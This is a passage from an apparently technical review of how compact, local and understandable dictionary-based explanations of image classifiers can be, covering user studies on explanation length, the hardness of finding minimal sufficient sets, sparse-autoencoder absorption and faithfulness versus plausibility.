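In every column, a new concept added more time than a new line, and in 2019 it added about five times as much. The last row shows that participants were faster when the concepts were not named. This surprised the researchers, who had expected names to save time by making the rules shorter.

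These were written rules, so one can't convert the seconds into a limit for pictures. Still, an atom the interrogator has never seen is much like a new concept. If the comparison holds, five familiar atoms may be easier to take in than two unfamiliar ones, and a mediator that reuses the same atoms from picture to picture saves the interrogator some effort.

Accuracy changed much less. In the 2018 study, it fell slightly as explanations got longer and rose slightly with more new concepts, but both effects were statistically significant only in the medical version. No change to the explanation had a significant effect on accuracy in the 2019 study. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity may make people think more slowly and carefully.

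The experiments don't show that long explanations are harmless. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people who found an explanation difficult could take longer over it, which a busy doctor might not do. They also excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, which left 452 of the 600 people in 2018 and 367 of the 900 in 2019. This removed people who were answering carelessly to collect the payment, but presumably also some who found the rules hard to follow. Lage and colleagues also cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues on predicting house prices, in which people simulated a system less accurately when its explanations were longer.

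### Recognising 8, 16 or 32 concepts

The study by Ramaswamy and colleagues is more relevant to atoms, because its explanations consist of visual concepts. They recruited 125 people online and divided them into four groups. Three groups received explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. For each of ten photographs, these participants marked which concepts were present, and the screen updated a score for each of four possible classes. They then guessed which class the classifier had chosen. The fourth group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

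| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Correct guesses of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Ten example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

"Concepts recognised" is the share of the concepts in the photograph that participants marked as present. With more concepts to check, participants spent longer on each photograph but less time on each concept (2.2 seconds with eight concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32). They may have missed more concepts because they hurried rather than because they had reached the limit of their memory.

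Recognition varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 25 to 29 percentage points. If the groups were about equal in size, the drop in recognition between 8 and 32 concepts is probably real, but the smaller drop between 16 and 32 could easily be due to chance.

The last column hardly changes. Guessing would give 25%, so the explanations helped, but eight concepts helped as much as 32. The researchers had picked photographs for which correctly marked concepts would always point to the classifier's answer. So when participants followed the scores but answered wrongly, it was because they had marked concepts incorrectly, and this happened about as often with short explanations as with long ones.

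Ramaswamy and colleagues also showed participants how often explanations of each length agreed with the classifier, and asked which length they would choose. Of the participants, 28% chose eight concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. Based on these answers, the researchers advise using fewer than 32 concepts, far below the 112 to 1,197 that existing methods use.

A limit of 32 concepts is generous on this evidence. Nearly three quarters of the participants preferred 16 or fewer, and recognition was ten points lower with 16 than with eight. Nothing in the study supports using more than eight if eight are enough to get the answer right. No group worked with fewer than eight, so the study doesn't show whether five would be better.

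Five atoms, the Naples group's choice, is therefore a reasonable number for an interrogator to look at, although nobody has tested that number with the group's atoms. More recent work hasn't settled the matter for other kinds of explanation either. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (November 2026), a paper on explaining decisions about tabular data with typical examples, still lists the effect of explanation size on people's performance and response time as something researchers need to measure.

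### When an explanation is too short

An explanation can also leave out so much that people form a wrong idea of the system. Kulesza and colleagues examined this in 2013 with a recommender system, separately varying how much of the truth the explanations contained ("completeness") and whether everything in them was true ("soundness"). According to Lage and colleagues' summary, completeness was important for building an accurate mental picture of how the system worked. The study was qualitative, so it doesn't provide a minimum length.

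For example, if the fox classifier relies on both a tail and snow, an explanation that shows only the tail is accurate but incomplete. The interrogator will wrongly expect the classifier to recognise a fox on grass.

Lage and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Bussone and colleagues of clinical decision-support systems, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but also made people rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented the over-reliance but reduced trust.

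How an explanation is arranged also matters. *Less or More* (2025) tested explanations of a language model's recommendations on very small devices. All of them slowed people down compared with no explanation. But permanently displayed structured explanations caused less than half the delay of unstructured ones, and participants found them less demanding to read.

Another way to choose a number is to add concepts until they stop improving the explanation. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) criticises developers for arbitrarily fixing the number of concepts to extract, at 10 or 25 in well-known methods. In its experiments, explanations from two methods got closer to the classifier's behaviour as the number of concepts grew, then levelled off, which suggests a natural place to stop. Several other methods barely improved with more concepts or got worse, so their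 longer explanations would take longer to read with little benefit.

Designers can also change the classifier so that it needs less explaining. Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Take 5*, built image classifiers whose final step uses five features per class, chosen from a total of 50. The classifiers kept 97% to 100% of the accuracy of a comparison network with 2,048 features. A list of five features fully describes what the final step uses for a class, but people still have to understand what those features are.

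### Sets that fix the answer

Memory and reading time limit how long an explanation can be, but they don't determine how short it can be without misleading people. One way to find that lower limit is to ask which atoms are enough to fix the classifier's answer. A set of atoms is sufficient if the classifier gives the same answer whenever those atoms are unchanged, even if the others change. A minimal sufficient explanation is a sufficient set from which no atom can be removed without making it insufficient.

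A sufficient set of atoms can be minimal in two senses. It is irreducible if removing any atom would make it insufficient, and smallest if no other sufficient set has fewer atoms. A smallest set is always irreducible, but an irreducible set may be much larger than the smallest one.

An example classifier gives a picture two points for a tail, one for pointed ears and one for a narrow muzzle, and answers "fox" if the total is at least two. The picture here contains all three features. The table shows the lowest possible total if only some of them are certain to stay.

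| Features that stay | Lowest total | Sufficient? | Irreducible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail | 2 | yes | yes, and the smallest |
| Ears | 1 | no | – |
| Muzzle | 1 | no | – |
| Ears, muzzle | 2 | yes | yes |
| Tail, ears | 3 | yes | no, the ears can go |
| Tail, muzzle | 3 | yes | no, the muzzle can go |
| Tail, ears, muzzle | 4 | yes | no |

A mediator can find an irreducible set by starting with all the features and trying to remove them one at a time. If it tries the ears first, it can remove them and then the muzzle, leaving only the tail. If it tries the tail first, it can remove it because the ears and muzzle still reach two points, but it must then keep both. The same picture and classifier yield an explanation with one feature or two, depending on the order of removal.

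Whether a set of features is sufficient also depends on how the features outside it are treated. Suppose the classifier answered "fox" only if the animal had a tail and wore no collar. If leaving a feature out means blanking it, the tail is sufficient. But if the features outside the set can take any value, a collar might appear, so the explanation must include "no collar", which additive atoms cannot express.

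### Why the smallest set is hard to find

Removing features one at a time takes at most one test per feature in a case like the fox, where each feature can only help. Finding the smallest set takes much more work, because the mediator may have to compare a huge number of sets. With 200 atoms, there are about 2.5 billion sets of five.

A cleverer search could avoid some of this work, but probably not all of it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) compares three types of classifier:

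- For a perceptron, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold as the fox classifier does, the problem is easy. One ranks the features by their contribution and takes them from the top.
- For a decision tree it is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves such problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.
- For a network with several layers it is harder still. Even checking whether one given set is sufficient can take very long, because the features outside it can vary in so many combinations. The mediator has to search through the sets and, for each set, through those combinations.

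The last difficulty disappears if leaving a feature out means replacing it with a fixed value, because running the classifier once is then enough to check a set. But *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) proves that finding the smallest set for a neural network is NP-complete even under this easier definition. The problem is also hard for some simple classifiers. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) shows that it is NP-complete for a classifier that copies the label of the most similar known example.

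Even a set close to the smallest can be hard to find. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) proves that for neural networks and large collections of decision trees, no fast method can guarantee a set within a bounded factor of the smallest unless P = NP, which would mean that fast methods exist for all NP-complete problems. These results concern the worst case, and a particular picture may be much easier. Still, a mediator cannot be expected to find the shortest possible explanation quickly for every picture.

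Presenting the "top five" contributions is right when contributions add up, as in the perceptron, and there are only two classes, because the largest contributions then form the smallest sufficient set. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) points out that with more classes this can fail even for an additive classifier, because each feature contributes differently against each rival class. For example, a narrow muzzle may separate a fox from a cat but not from a wolf, while orange fur may do the reverse, so no single ranking of features works for both comparisons.

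In transformers, the type of network behind current language models, choosing the components that contribute most to a prediction often gives a set that doesn't reproduce it. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) searched for small sets of components that reproduce a prediction when everything else at that position is set to zero. The same number of components, chosen by highest contribution, reproduced the prediction in 0% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Random sets of the same size never did.

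### How long the sets are in vision models

Several methods from 2026 find irreducible sets for image classifiers. Khadka and colleagues adapted a technique that programmers use to isolate the cause of a crash. In their example, a network has eight internal units and needs only units 2 and 4 for its answer. Switching off units 5 to 8 leaves the answer unchanged, so the method discards all four after one test. It can't discard either half of the remaining four, so it tests them one at a time and drops units 1 and 3. The method guarantees only that removing any single unit from the final set would change the answer. Removing two together might still leave it unchanged. The researchers measured the quality of the resulting heat maps but did not report how many units the sets contained.

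Two other studies do give an idea of the length, and their results differ enormously.

| Study | Units available | Units outside the set | Length of the sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoarau and colleagues | 512 network features | may take any value from 0 to 1 | 354 to 434 on average |
| Canizales and colleagues | 150 to 300 named concepts | erased | one to four in the examples they discuss |

Hoarau and colleagues worked with a network that distinguishes cats, dogs and birds. They removed features until the remaining set was irreducible. On average, this set still contained between 69% and 85% of all the features, depending on the order of removal. It came with a mathematical guarantee but was far too long for anyone to read.

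The sets are large partly because the definition is strict. A set must hold for every combination of values in the other features, including combinations that no real picture would produce. The researchers also observed that several features often encode the same thing, so each contributes little and the set needs many of them. They therefore merge the set into one heat map. The interrogator then has only one image to look at, but must again work out what the bright areas mean.

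In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) started with concepts that already had names. They erased concepts from a network's internal activations and checked whether its answer stayed the same. Some sets of concepts contained only one, such as "harbour" for a picture of a ship or "forest" for a deer. Sets of one or two concepts applied to more pictures than larger sets did.

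These short lengths should be treated with some caution. One of the three search methods was limited to sets of at most two concepts, which adds to the number of short sets. All three also rely on the assumption that restoring an erased concept never turns the original answer into a different one, which makes it possible to check a set with a single run of the network. The researchers give evidence for this assumption, but it is not true of every network. A short set may also make little sense. For example, one of the most widely shared explanations for pictures of ships consisted of "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea".

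A picture can also have many irreducible sets. For correctly classified cars, one search found an average of 43 per picture and another found 548. For pictures of lakes that a network had mistaken for pasture, the average was 10,234. A mediator that shows one of these sets gives a compact explanation, but many others would have fixed the answer equally well, and some of them contain quite different concepts.

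*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) treats the size of an explanation and the number of explanations as separate properties. In its example, a system recommends the beach because the weather is hot. The statement "if it had not been hot, the decision would have been different" is one short explanation. A method that lists circumstances that would have changed the decision, such as mild or freezing weather, returns eight explanations.

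Canizales and colleagues look for explanations that many pictures share, so that fewer are needed. In most of the cases they examined, ten or fewer explanations were enough for at least one to apply to each picture in a group, such as all the correctly classified cars.

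## Where the criteria conflict

A larger dictionary allows shorter explanations, but its atoms are harder to understand and less local. With a dictionary of strokes, it takes two or three atoms to compose a handwritten 4. If the dictionary also holds twenty complete 4s, one atom may be enough, but the twenty look almost the same, and each is a prototype of the whole digit rather than a part of it.

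### Description length

An explanation with five atoms from a dictionary of 25 is one of 53,130 possible selections. Identifying it takes log₂ 53,130, or about 15.7 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. If the dictionary has 200 atoms, it takes 31.2 bits. Both explanations consist of five small pictures, so a designer who only counts atoms would rate them as equally compact.

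Description length is the total number of bits needed to communicate something, in this case which atoms compose a picture and how much of each. Suppose that each coefficient takes 5 bits and that the following selections reproduce a picture equally well:

| Dictionary | Atoms used | Bits to identify them | Bits for coefficients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 atoms | 7 | 18.9 | 35 | 53.9 |
| 25 atoms | 8 | 20.0 | 40 | 60.0 |
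| 200 atoms | 5 | 31.2 | 25 | 56.2 |

The larger dictionary is worth having if it replaces eight atoms with five, but not if it replaces seven with five. Researchers have long used this principle, called minimum description length (MDL), to choose models. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) applied it to dictionaries, where the number of atoms and the required sparseness are otherwise hard to set.

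Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, used it to judge explanations. If $L_0$ atoms out of $D$ are active and each coefficient takes $B$ bits, the description needs at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. One dictionary for the language model GPT-2 has 25,000 atoms, of which 65 are active at a time. With 7 bits per coefficient, this makes 1,405 bits for each token (a word or piece of a word). Sending the network's 768 activations directly would take 5,376. At the other extreme, a dictionary could hold a separate atom for every possible text of 128 tokens and use one at a time. The paper puts this at 13,993 bits, apparently because it multiplies two numbers that the formula adds. The formula gives about 2,006, which is still more than 1,405.

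Their second experiment is closer to the Naples work because it used the same handwritten digits. They trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes to reconstruct the digits equally well, then compared description lengths. Small dictionaries needed many atoms per digit, and the atoms showed small fragments. Very large dictionaries needed few atoms per digit, but these looked like complete digits from the collection. A dictionary between these sizes gave the shortest description. Its atoms were longer strokes that could occur in several digits, much like what the Naples group hoped to find. However, only the researchers themselves looked at the atoms to judge them.

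Bits also measure a computer's effort better than a person's. A person can recognise a sleeve as easily in a dictionary of 200 atoms as in one of 25. Learning an unfamiliar atom takes effort, which the formula above leaves out. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) includes a penalty for every atom the dictionary uses at all, alongside penalties for the coefficients and the remaining error. Over thousands of pictures, the penalty per picture becomes negligible, but an interrogator who asks about one picture cannot spread the effort of learning the atoms in this way.

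### Smaller parts

The more local the atoms are, the more of them it takes to compose a picture. Suppose a garment covers 400 of the 784 pixels. An atom with a sparseness of 0.6 has about 139 equally bright pixels, so three atoms could cover the garment. At 0.8 an atom has about 41, so it takes at least ten. If the mediator shows only five of these, they can cover at most about half of the garment. Fixing both the sparseness of the atoms and the number shown therefore limits how much of the picture an explanation can cover.

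Smaller atoms also become harder to understand. Apicella and colleagues chose sparseness values of no more than 0.8 partly because atoms can otherwise turn into "a cloud of points". Hoyer's formula can't prevent this. It gives sixteen pixels the same sparseness whether they form a square block, with a boundary of 16 pixel sides, or are all isolated, with a boundary of 64. A total variation penalty does distinguish the two, because it penalizes the length of the boundary.

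Keeping the pixels together only partly solves the problem. A short piece of black line is connected and very local, but it could belong to almost any digit. The interrogator would understand what it is but not why the classifier answered "4".

### Near-duplicates

According to Apicella and colleagues, a good dictionary reconstructs the pictures accurately, uses few atoms for each picture, and has atoms that are sparse and as distinct from each other as possible. Their learning algorithm constrains sparseness but not distinctness. Suppose the sleeves of a T-shirt should have a weight of 0.9 and the body 0.5. If the dictionary has three nearly identical sleeve atoms, each may get 0.3. The body then ranks first, and the sleeves take three of the explanation's five places.

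Requiring sparser coefficients would put the weight back on one sleeve atom, but it could be a different atom for each picture. The explanations of two T-shirts with the same sleeves might then share no sleeve atom, which would make them as hard to compare as explanations made of LIME's patches.

The Naples group thought that enforcing distinct atoms during learning might take too much computation, so they clustered the finished dictionary down to 25 atoms instead. This halves the bits needed to identify five atoms, but some pictures may then need more than five atoms.

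In *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2021) trained a classifier together with its explainer, aiming for short explanations from a small dictionary of atoms. One part of the training objective concentrates each picture's weight on a few atoms. On its own, this could produce one atom per class, so that a fox would be explained by a "fox" atom. A second part therefore evens out the use of atoms across many pictures. With 24 atoms for ten kinds of sketches, the explainer agreed with the classifier on 90.8% of test pictures. In a survey about ten of the atoms, 20 people accepted 77.5% of the correct descriptions and rejected 83.7% of the incorrect ones. The researchers had written all the descriptions, so the survey tested whether people recognize a suggested meaning, not whether they would find it unaided.

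### Splitting and absorption

Sparse autoencoders can have tens of thousands of atoms, and the pressure to use only a few at a time has two well-known side effects, splitting and absorption. In splitting, several narrow atoms replace a general one. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of separate atoms for commas and question marks, with none for punctuation marks in general. Splitting increases with dictionary size. In absorption, the general atom remains but develops exceptions. An atom for female names may stop responding to "Lily" once another atom specialises in that name, so the first atom then means "female name except for Lily".

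*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains why training can favour absorption. Suppose that 25% of pictures show an animal and 5% show a fox. One dictionary has an atom for animals and another for whatever distinguishes foxes from other animals. Fox pictures use both, so the average is 0.30 active atoms per picture. A second dictionary has an atom for animals and one for complete foxes, including what they share with other animals. Fox pictures need only the fox atom, so the average falls to 0.25. Both dictionaries reconstruct the pictures perfectly, so training that rewards few active atoms favours the second. An interrogator who read the second dictionary's explanation of a fox picture would find no "animal" atom and might conclude that the classifier had not detected an animal.

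Description length is less one-sided. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare a dictionary with separate atoms for two properties to one that adds a third atom for their combination. The table applies their formulas to ears and a muzzle, each present in 10% of pictures.

| Ears and muzzle appear together in | Dictionary | Atoms per picture | Bits per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of pictures | two separate atoms | 0.20 | 0.938 |
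| 1% of pictures | with a combined atom | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 8% of pictures | two separate atoms | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 8% of pictures | with a combined atom | 0.12 | 0.685 |

The combined atom always reduces the number of atoms, but it reduces the number of bits only when the two parts usually occur together. That is a sensible rule for avoiding pointless atoms, but it is bad for locality because the parts of one object usually occur together. Minimising description length would merge a fox's ears and muzzle into a larger atom, and may well merge the sole and heel of a shoe into a "shoe shape".

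Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a code for animals and foxes that first records whether there is an animal and then, only if there is, whether it is a fox. They show that this code is always shorter than one with separate atoms for "fox" and "other animal". With the percentages above, it takes 0.992 bits instead of 1.008. Minimising bits would therefore keep the animal atom active for foxes, although the code is less than 2% shorter here.

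The same pressure can also eliminate the specific atoms. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, examine when "apple", "banana" and "pear" collapse into a shared "fruit" atom, which they also call absorption. In their model, each fruit consists of a shared direction plus a specific part of size $\alpha$, and every active atom costs $\lambda$. With $k$ fruits present, describing each one costs $\lambda k$. Using only "fruit" costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$, so it is at least as cheap once

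$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha^2 = 0.5$, the threshold is 1 for two fruits and about 0.67 for four. In 12 of 16 settings, autoencoders trained on artificial data switched about where the formula predicted.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. Researchers measured these rates by comparing atoms with directions trained to match human categories. But if the network represents foxes separately from other animals, an animal atom that excludes foxes may describe the network correctly.

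### Remedies

Matryoshka autoencoders are one remedy for general atoms that fail to activate when a more specific atom does. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes training them to reconstruct the input from the first atoms in the list alone, then from longer lists that include those atoms, up to the full dictionary. In one case with 65,536 atoms, the shortest list had 2,048. An animal atom in that list has to activate for foxes too, because the first reconstruction can't use a fox atom from further down. On the artificial data in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), general atoms stayed active whichever specific atom was active with them.

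*C²R* traces both side effects to counting active atoms separately for each input. If 100 inputs share a property, a dictionary can represent it with one atom for all of them, or with one atom for half and a near-duplicate for the rest. Each input uses one atom either way, so the usual count is the same. *C²R* instead squares each atom's activations, adds them up over all the inputs and takes the square root. If every activation is 1, the penalty is √100 = 10 for the single atom and √50 + √50 ≈ 14.1 for the two near-duplicates. The penalty applies only to atoms that point in similar directions, since otherwise it would merge unrelated ones.

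The paper compared this penalty with two other remedies on the language model Gemma-2-2B, training each version five times. OrtSAE penalises atoms for pointing in similar directions. Batch TopK is the standard design that the other three modify. The interpretability score measures how well a language model can predict an atom's activity from a label.

| Method | Absorption rate | Interpretability score | Reconstruction score |
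|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 | 0.931 | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.930 | 0.962 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.931 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.931 | 0.960 |

Matryoshka has the lowest absorption rate by a clear margin and reconstructs the activations only slightly less accurately. *C²R* presents its own method as the best compromise because of that small loss in accuracy. The difference between C²R and OrtSAE could be due to chance.

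The interpretability scores hardly differ, even though absorption is five times as common in the first row as in the last. A label such as "female names" predicts an atom's activity well even if the atom fails to activate on one name. A dictionary can therefore score perfectly on label-based tests of understandability even though its general atoms have exceptions that are missing from the labels.

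### AtomEx

Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEx*, try to satisfy all three criteria at once. Their method explains one class of a finished image classifier at a time with a scorecard. The card for "school bus" has six groups of image regions, which the researchers describe as roof signs and lights, window rows, yellow panels, wheels, dark glass and the road beneath. A group earns points if it covers enough of the picture, and the card accepts the picture as a school bus if the total reaches 5. One bus earned 14 points. An ambulance earned 2, for its wheels. In symbols, the card accepts the picture if

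$$\sum_k p_k\,\mathbf{1}[a_k > m_k] \ge T,$$

where $a_k$ is the share of the picture that group $k$ covers, $m_k$ is its threshold, $p_k$ is its number of points and $T$ is the required total. The bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and as 0 otherwise.

The method learns the groups before it learns the card. It divides the picture into a 56 × 56 grid, takes the classifier's internal description of each position, and assigns the position to the most similar of 20 learned prototypes. Ten of the groups can contribute to the explanation, and the other ten hold what the explanation can ignore. A small neural network, the surrogate, receives only the maps of the first ten groups and learns to reproduce the classifier's yes-or-no decisions for the class. Training adjusts the prototypes along with the surrogate, so the groups come to contain what the decision requires. The researchers then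 freeze the groups, discard the surrogate, and fit the card's points and thresholds. When they trained a card directly, the groups grew larger and less specific.

This design avoids some of the conflicts. No position belongs to two groups, so near-duplicates cannot share the same evidence. The method doesn't have to reconstruct the picture, so it can use small groups without needing many of them. A penalty on total variation reduces how scattered they are. On average over three classes, the penalty reduced the share of the picture covered by the groups from 52% to 20% without lowering agreement with the classifier. Each group still consisted of 11 to 19 separate pieces, compared with 32 to 53 without the penalty.

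The cards are short. The researchers fitted three for each of 20 randomly chosen classes, and 58 of the 60 use four to six groups. Their balanced fidelity, which averages their agreement with the classifier on pictures it accepts and on pictures it rejects, was 98.4%. The surrogate reached 98.9%, so simplifying it into a card lowered balanced fidelity by half a percentage point.

Most of the rejected pictures in that test were easy to reject because they came from random classes. When the researchers used pictures from the five most similar classes, the cards correctly rejected only 62% of those that the classifier rejected, and the surrogate 65%. For beagles the figures were 16% and 34%, so the card accepted most pictures of similar classes as beagles and would do little to explain why a dog is a beagle and not another kind of hound. Subtracting points for evidence against the class raised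 the card's figure from 16% to 31%. The card's brevity explains part of the beagle result, but even the surrogate failed on two thirds of the pictures, so most of the necessary information was already missing from the groups or from what the surrogate could learn from them.

The groups are also harder to understand than their names suggest. The beagle card requires 6 points and gives 5 for "top of the head". A black dog in the paper earns 4 points for its ears and back. It has a head, but the "top of the head" group hardly responds to it, so a person who relied on the name would add 5 points and wrongly predict "beagle". Some thresholds are impossible to judge by eye. The neck and back must cover at least 1.28% of the picture, and on the black dog they cover exactly that.

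Tredowicz and colleagues tested whether people can use the cards, although their conclusion still treats this as an open question. Thirty volunteers studied a card and six solved examples for each of three classes, without being told what the class was. They then predicted the classifier's answer for eight new photographs per class. They were right 60.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 87.5% for applying the cards perfectly. They were right on 79.3% of photographs of the class itself, but on 53.3% of photographs of similar objects that both the card and the classifier rejected, which is close to chance. The test deliberately included many similar objects, so people would probably do better on ordinary pictures. The volunteers could look at the card at any time, so the study doesn't show whether they would remember it.

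Each card is also compact only because every class has its own set of groups. At five groups per class, a classifier with 1,000 classes would need 1,000 cards and about 5,000 groups. That would not be a problem for someone interested only in school buses, but someone who wanted to understand the whole classifier would again face a very large dictionary.

### Clarity

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, propose a single score for concept bottleneck models, which base their answers on a list of predicted concepts. The score combines sparsity $S$, the share of available concepts that are inactive for a picture, precision $P$, the share of active concepts that human annotators had marked as present, and accuracy $A$, the share of pictures classified correctly. Clarity is their harmonic mean:

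$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{S} + \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{A}}$$

Clarity is the harmonic mean of $S$, $P$ and $A$, so it stays low if any one of them is low. With $S = 0.84$, $P = 0.15$ and $A = 0.83$, the ordinary average is 0.61, but Clarity is 0.33.

These are roughly the values of one of their models for 200 bird species and 312 concepts. The table shows four models that use the same image features. Three take their concepts from a network that measures how well a picture matches a phrase, and the fourth uses detectors trained on the annotations. The models also differ in how training limits the number of active concepts. The numbers of active concepts follow from the reported sparsity.

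| Source of concepts | Method of limiting them | Accuracy | Active concepts | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching phrases | penalty on total activation | 68.8% | about 8 | 17.5% | 0.37 |
| Matching phrases | penalty on number active | 83.2% | about 51 | 15.3% | 0.33 |
| Matching phrases | random on-off switches | 76.4% | about 14 | 18.2% | 0.38 |
| Trained detectors | random on-off switches | 77.5% | about 11 | 53.8% | 0.72 |

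The model in the first row explains its answer with about eight concepts, a readable number, but only one or two of them are typically true of the bird. It still identifies more than two thirds of the birds correctly. The third and fourth models are almost equally accurate and concise, yet the fourth is about three times as precise. Classifiers can evidently use a concept to stand for something else that helps them recognise the species. An explanation may then list "red bill" for a bird whose bill is black, which would mislead a reader who knows the word.

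The formula gives compactness very little weight because it measures sparsity against the whole list. If the fourth model had 51 active concepts instead of 11, its sparsity would fall only from 0.966 to 0.837, and its Clarity from 0.72 to 0.69. Yet 51 concepts is well over the limit of 32 that participants suggested in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study. The score also leaves out locality. A concept counts as correct if it is true of the bird, even if the classifier inferred the colour of the tail from the head.

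Panousis and Marcos compared the score with people's judgements. Fifty participants each saw the active concepts for 30 pictures, with a number showing how strongly each concept counted for or against the model's answer. They used a five-point scale to rate whether the model had classified each picture correctly. Each model's average rating served as a measure of trust.

| Measure | Correlation with trust |
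|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.97 |
| Precision | 0.94 |
| Sparsity | 0.63 |
| Accuracy | −0.47 |

The reported significance levels imply that these correlations rest on only eight models, which is too few to show that Clarity predicts trust better than precision alone. Removing sparsity from the formula left the correlation unchanged. The last two correlations are not statistically significant, but the negative one is still worrying because participants were supposed to judge whether the answers were right, and the models they trusted more were, if anything, less accurate.

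## Whether an explanation that meets the criteria is true of the classifier

None of the three criteria depends on what the classifier does. Someone could confirm that the atoms in an explanation are understandable, local and few without running the classifier, so the explanation's faithfulness to the classifier needs to be tested separately.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Their paper is about language systems, but the distinction applies equally to images. In one of their examples, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation would do more harm than an obviously bad one, because the judge may act on reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction.

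Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't measure faithfulness by judging explanations, because anyone able to judge it would already understand the system and not need an explanation. They also reject using improvements in people's decisions as a measure of faithfulness. They imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when a system's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the system at the right times and make better decisions, even though every highlight was false. By this argument, the Naples group's visual inspection of its atoms and the matching and naming tests could establish only that the atoms were plausible.

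They also advise asking how faithful a method is, and for which classifiers and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful or not. Every explanation leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input for which it is wrong.

### Why a coefficient is not a measure of importance

In the four-pixel example, both atoms in the explanation have a coefficient of 1, although one of them covers the first two pixels, which the classifier ignores. Removing that atom leaves the probability at 0.881, while removing the other, which covers the fourth pixel, lowers it to 0.5.

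An explanation can also omit the atom that determines the classifier's output. Suppose a classifier responds only to a faint mark in the corner of a picture and outputs the probability $\sigma(40m)$, where $m$ is the brightness of the mark. With $m = 0.1$ the probability is 0.982, and without the mark it is 0.5. The mark's atom has a coefficient of only 0.1, so a mediator that shows the five largest coefficients will probably leave it out.

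Importance concerns what an atom contributes to the answer, and nothing in the reconstruction of a picture ties this to the atom's coefficient.

A fair defence of the criteria is that the 2019 proposal presents them as conditions for interpretability, not for truth, and describes its results as hypotheses. Those hypotheses remain untested, however.

They can also reply that the search does use the classifier, because it favors composed pictures that the classifier assigns to the right class. In the four-pixel example, this raised the relevant atom's coefficient to about 1.83 at the lower distance weight, while the other atom's coefficient stayed at 1. Someone who compared these coefficients with those of an exact copy could tell which atom the classifier had responded to, but the mediator doesn't show this comparison.

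The classifier's influence also fades as its confidence grows. If $p$ is the probability it assigns to the class, a small increase in the fourth pixel raises the first term of the objective at the rate

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_4}\log \sigma(2x_4 - 2x_3) = 2(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.881$ this is about 0.24, which is why the search returned an exact copy of the input for any distance weight above that. For an equally sensitive classifier that is 99.9% confident, the rate is 0.002. Almost any distance weight would then produce an exact copy, and the coefficients would depend on the picture alone. (This leaves out the sparseness term, which can remove atoms but, near such a confident answer, gets little guidance from the classifier about which ones.)

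### Pictures unlike any in the training data

Lowering the distance weight gives the classifier more influence, but the composed picture can then become less like real ones. With 200 atoms, the search might return a blurred or exaggerated garment unlike anything in the training data. The classifier may give such a picture a high probability for reasons that did not affect its answer to the original.

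*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* discusses this problem for explanation methods that alter their inputs. A strongly non-linear classifier can behave unpredictably on unrealistic inputs, so its behaviour on them may be a poor guide to how it treats real ones. Researchers have exploited this by modifying a classifier's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide that it relied on undesirable features for real ones. The same method could mislead a mediator that submits only composed pictures, for instance if a company wanted to hide what its classifier used.

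The distance weight cannot solve both problems, because a weight high enough to keep the pictures realistic leaves the classifier little influence on the coefficients.

### Propagating relevance to the atoms

The Naples group's later method avoids this choice by separating two tasks that Explanation Maximization combines. It first finds coefficients that reconstruct the picture, without using the classifier, and then calculates how relevant each atom was to the classifier's output.

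In the version that Apicella and colleagues tested with dictionaries in 2020, the mediator places a decoder in front of the classifier. The decoder is a single network layer that multiplies the coefficients $h$ by the atoms $V$ and adds the residual $r = x - Vh$, the part of the picture $x$ that the atoms don't reconstruct. Its output is $Vh + r = x$, so the classifier receives the original picture rather than an approximation.

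Layer-wise relevance propagation then carries the output back through the classifier to the pixels, as it does for a heat map, and continues one layer further to the atoms. In the simplest version of the rule, each atom receives a share of a pixel's relevance in proportion to how much of that pixel's brightness it supplies:

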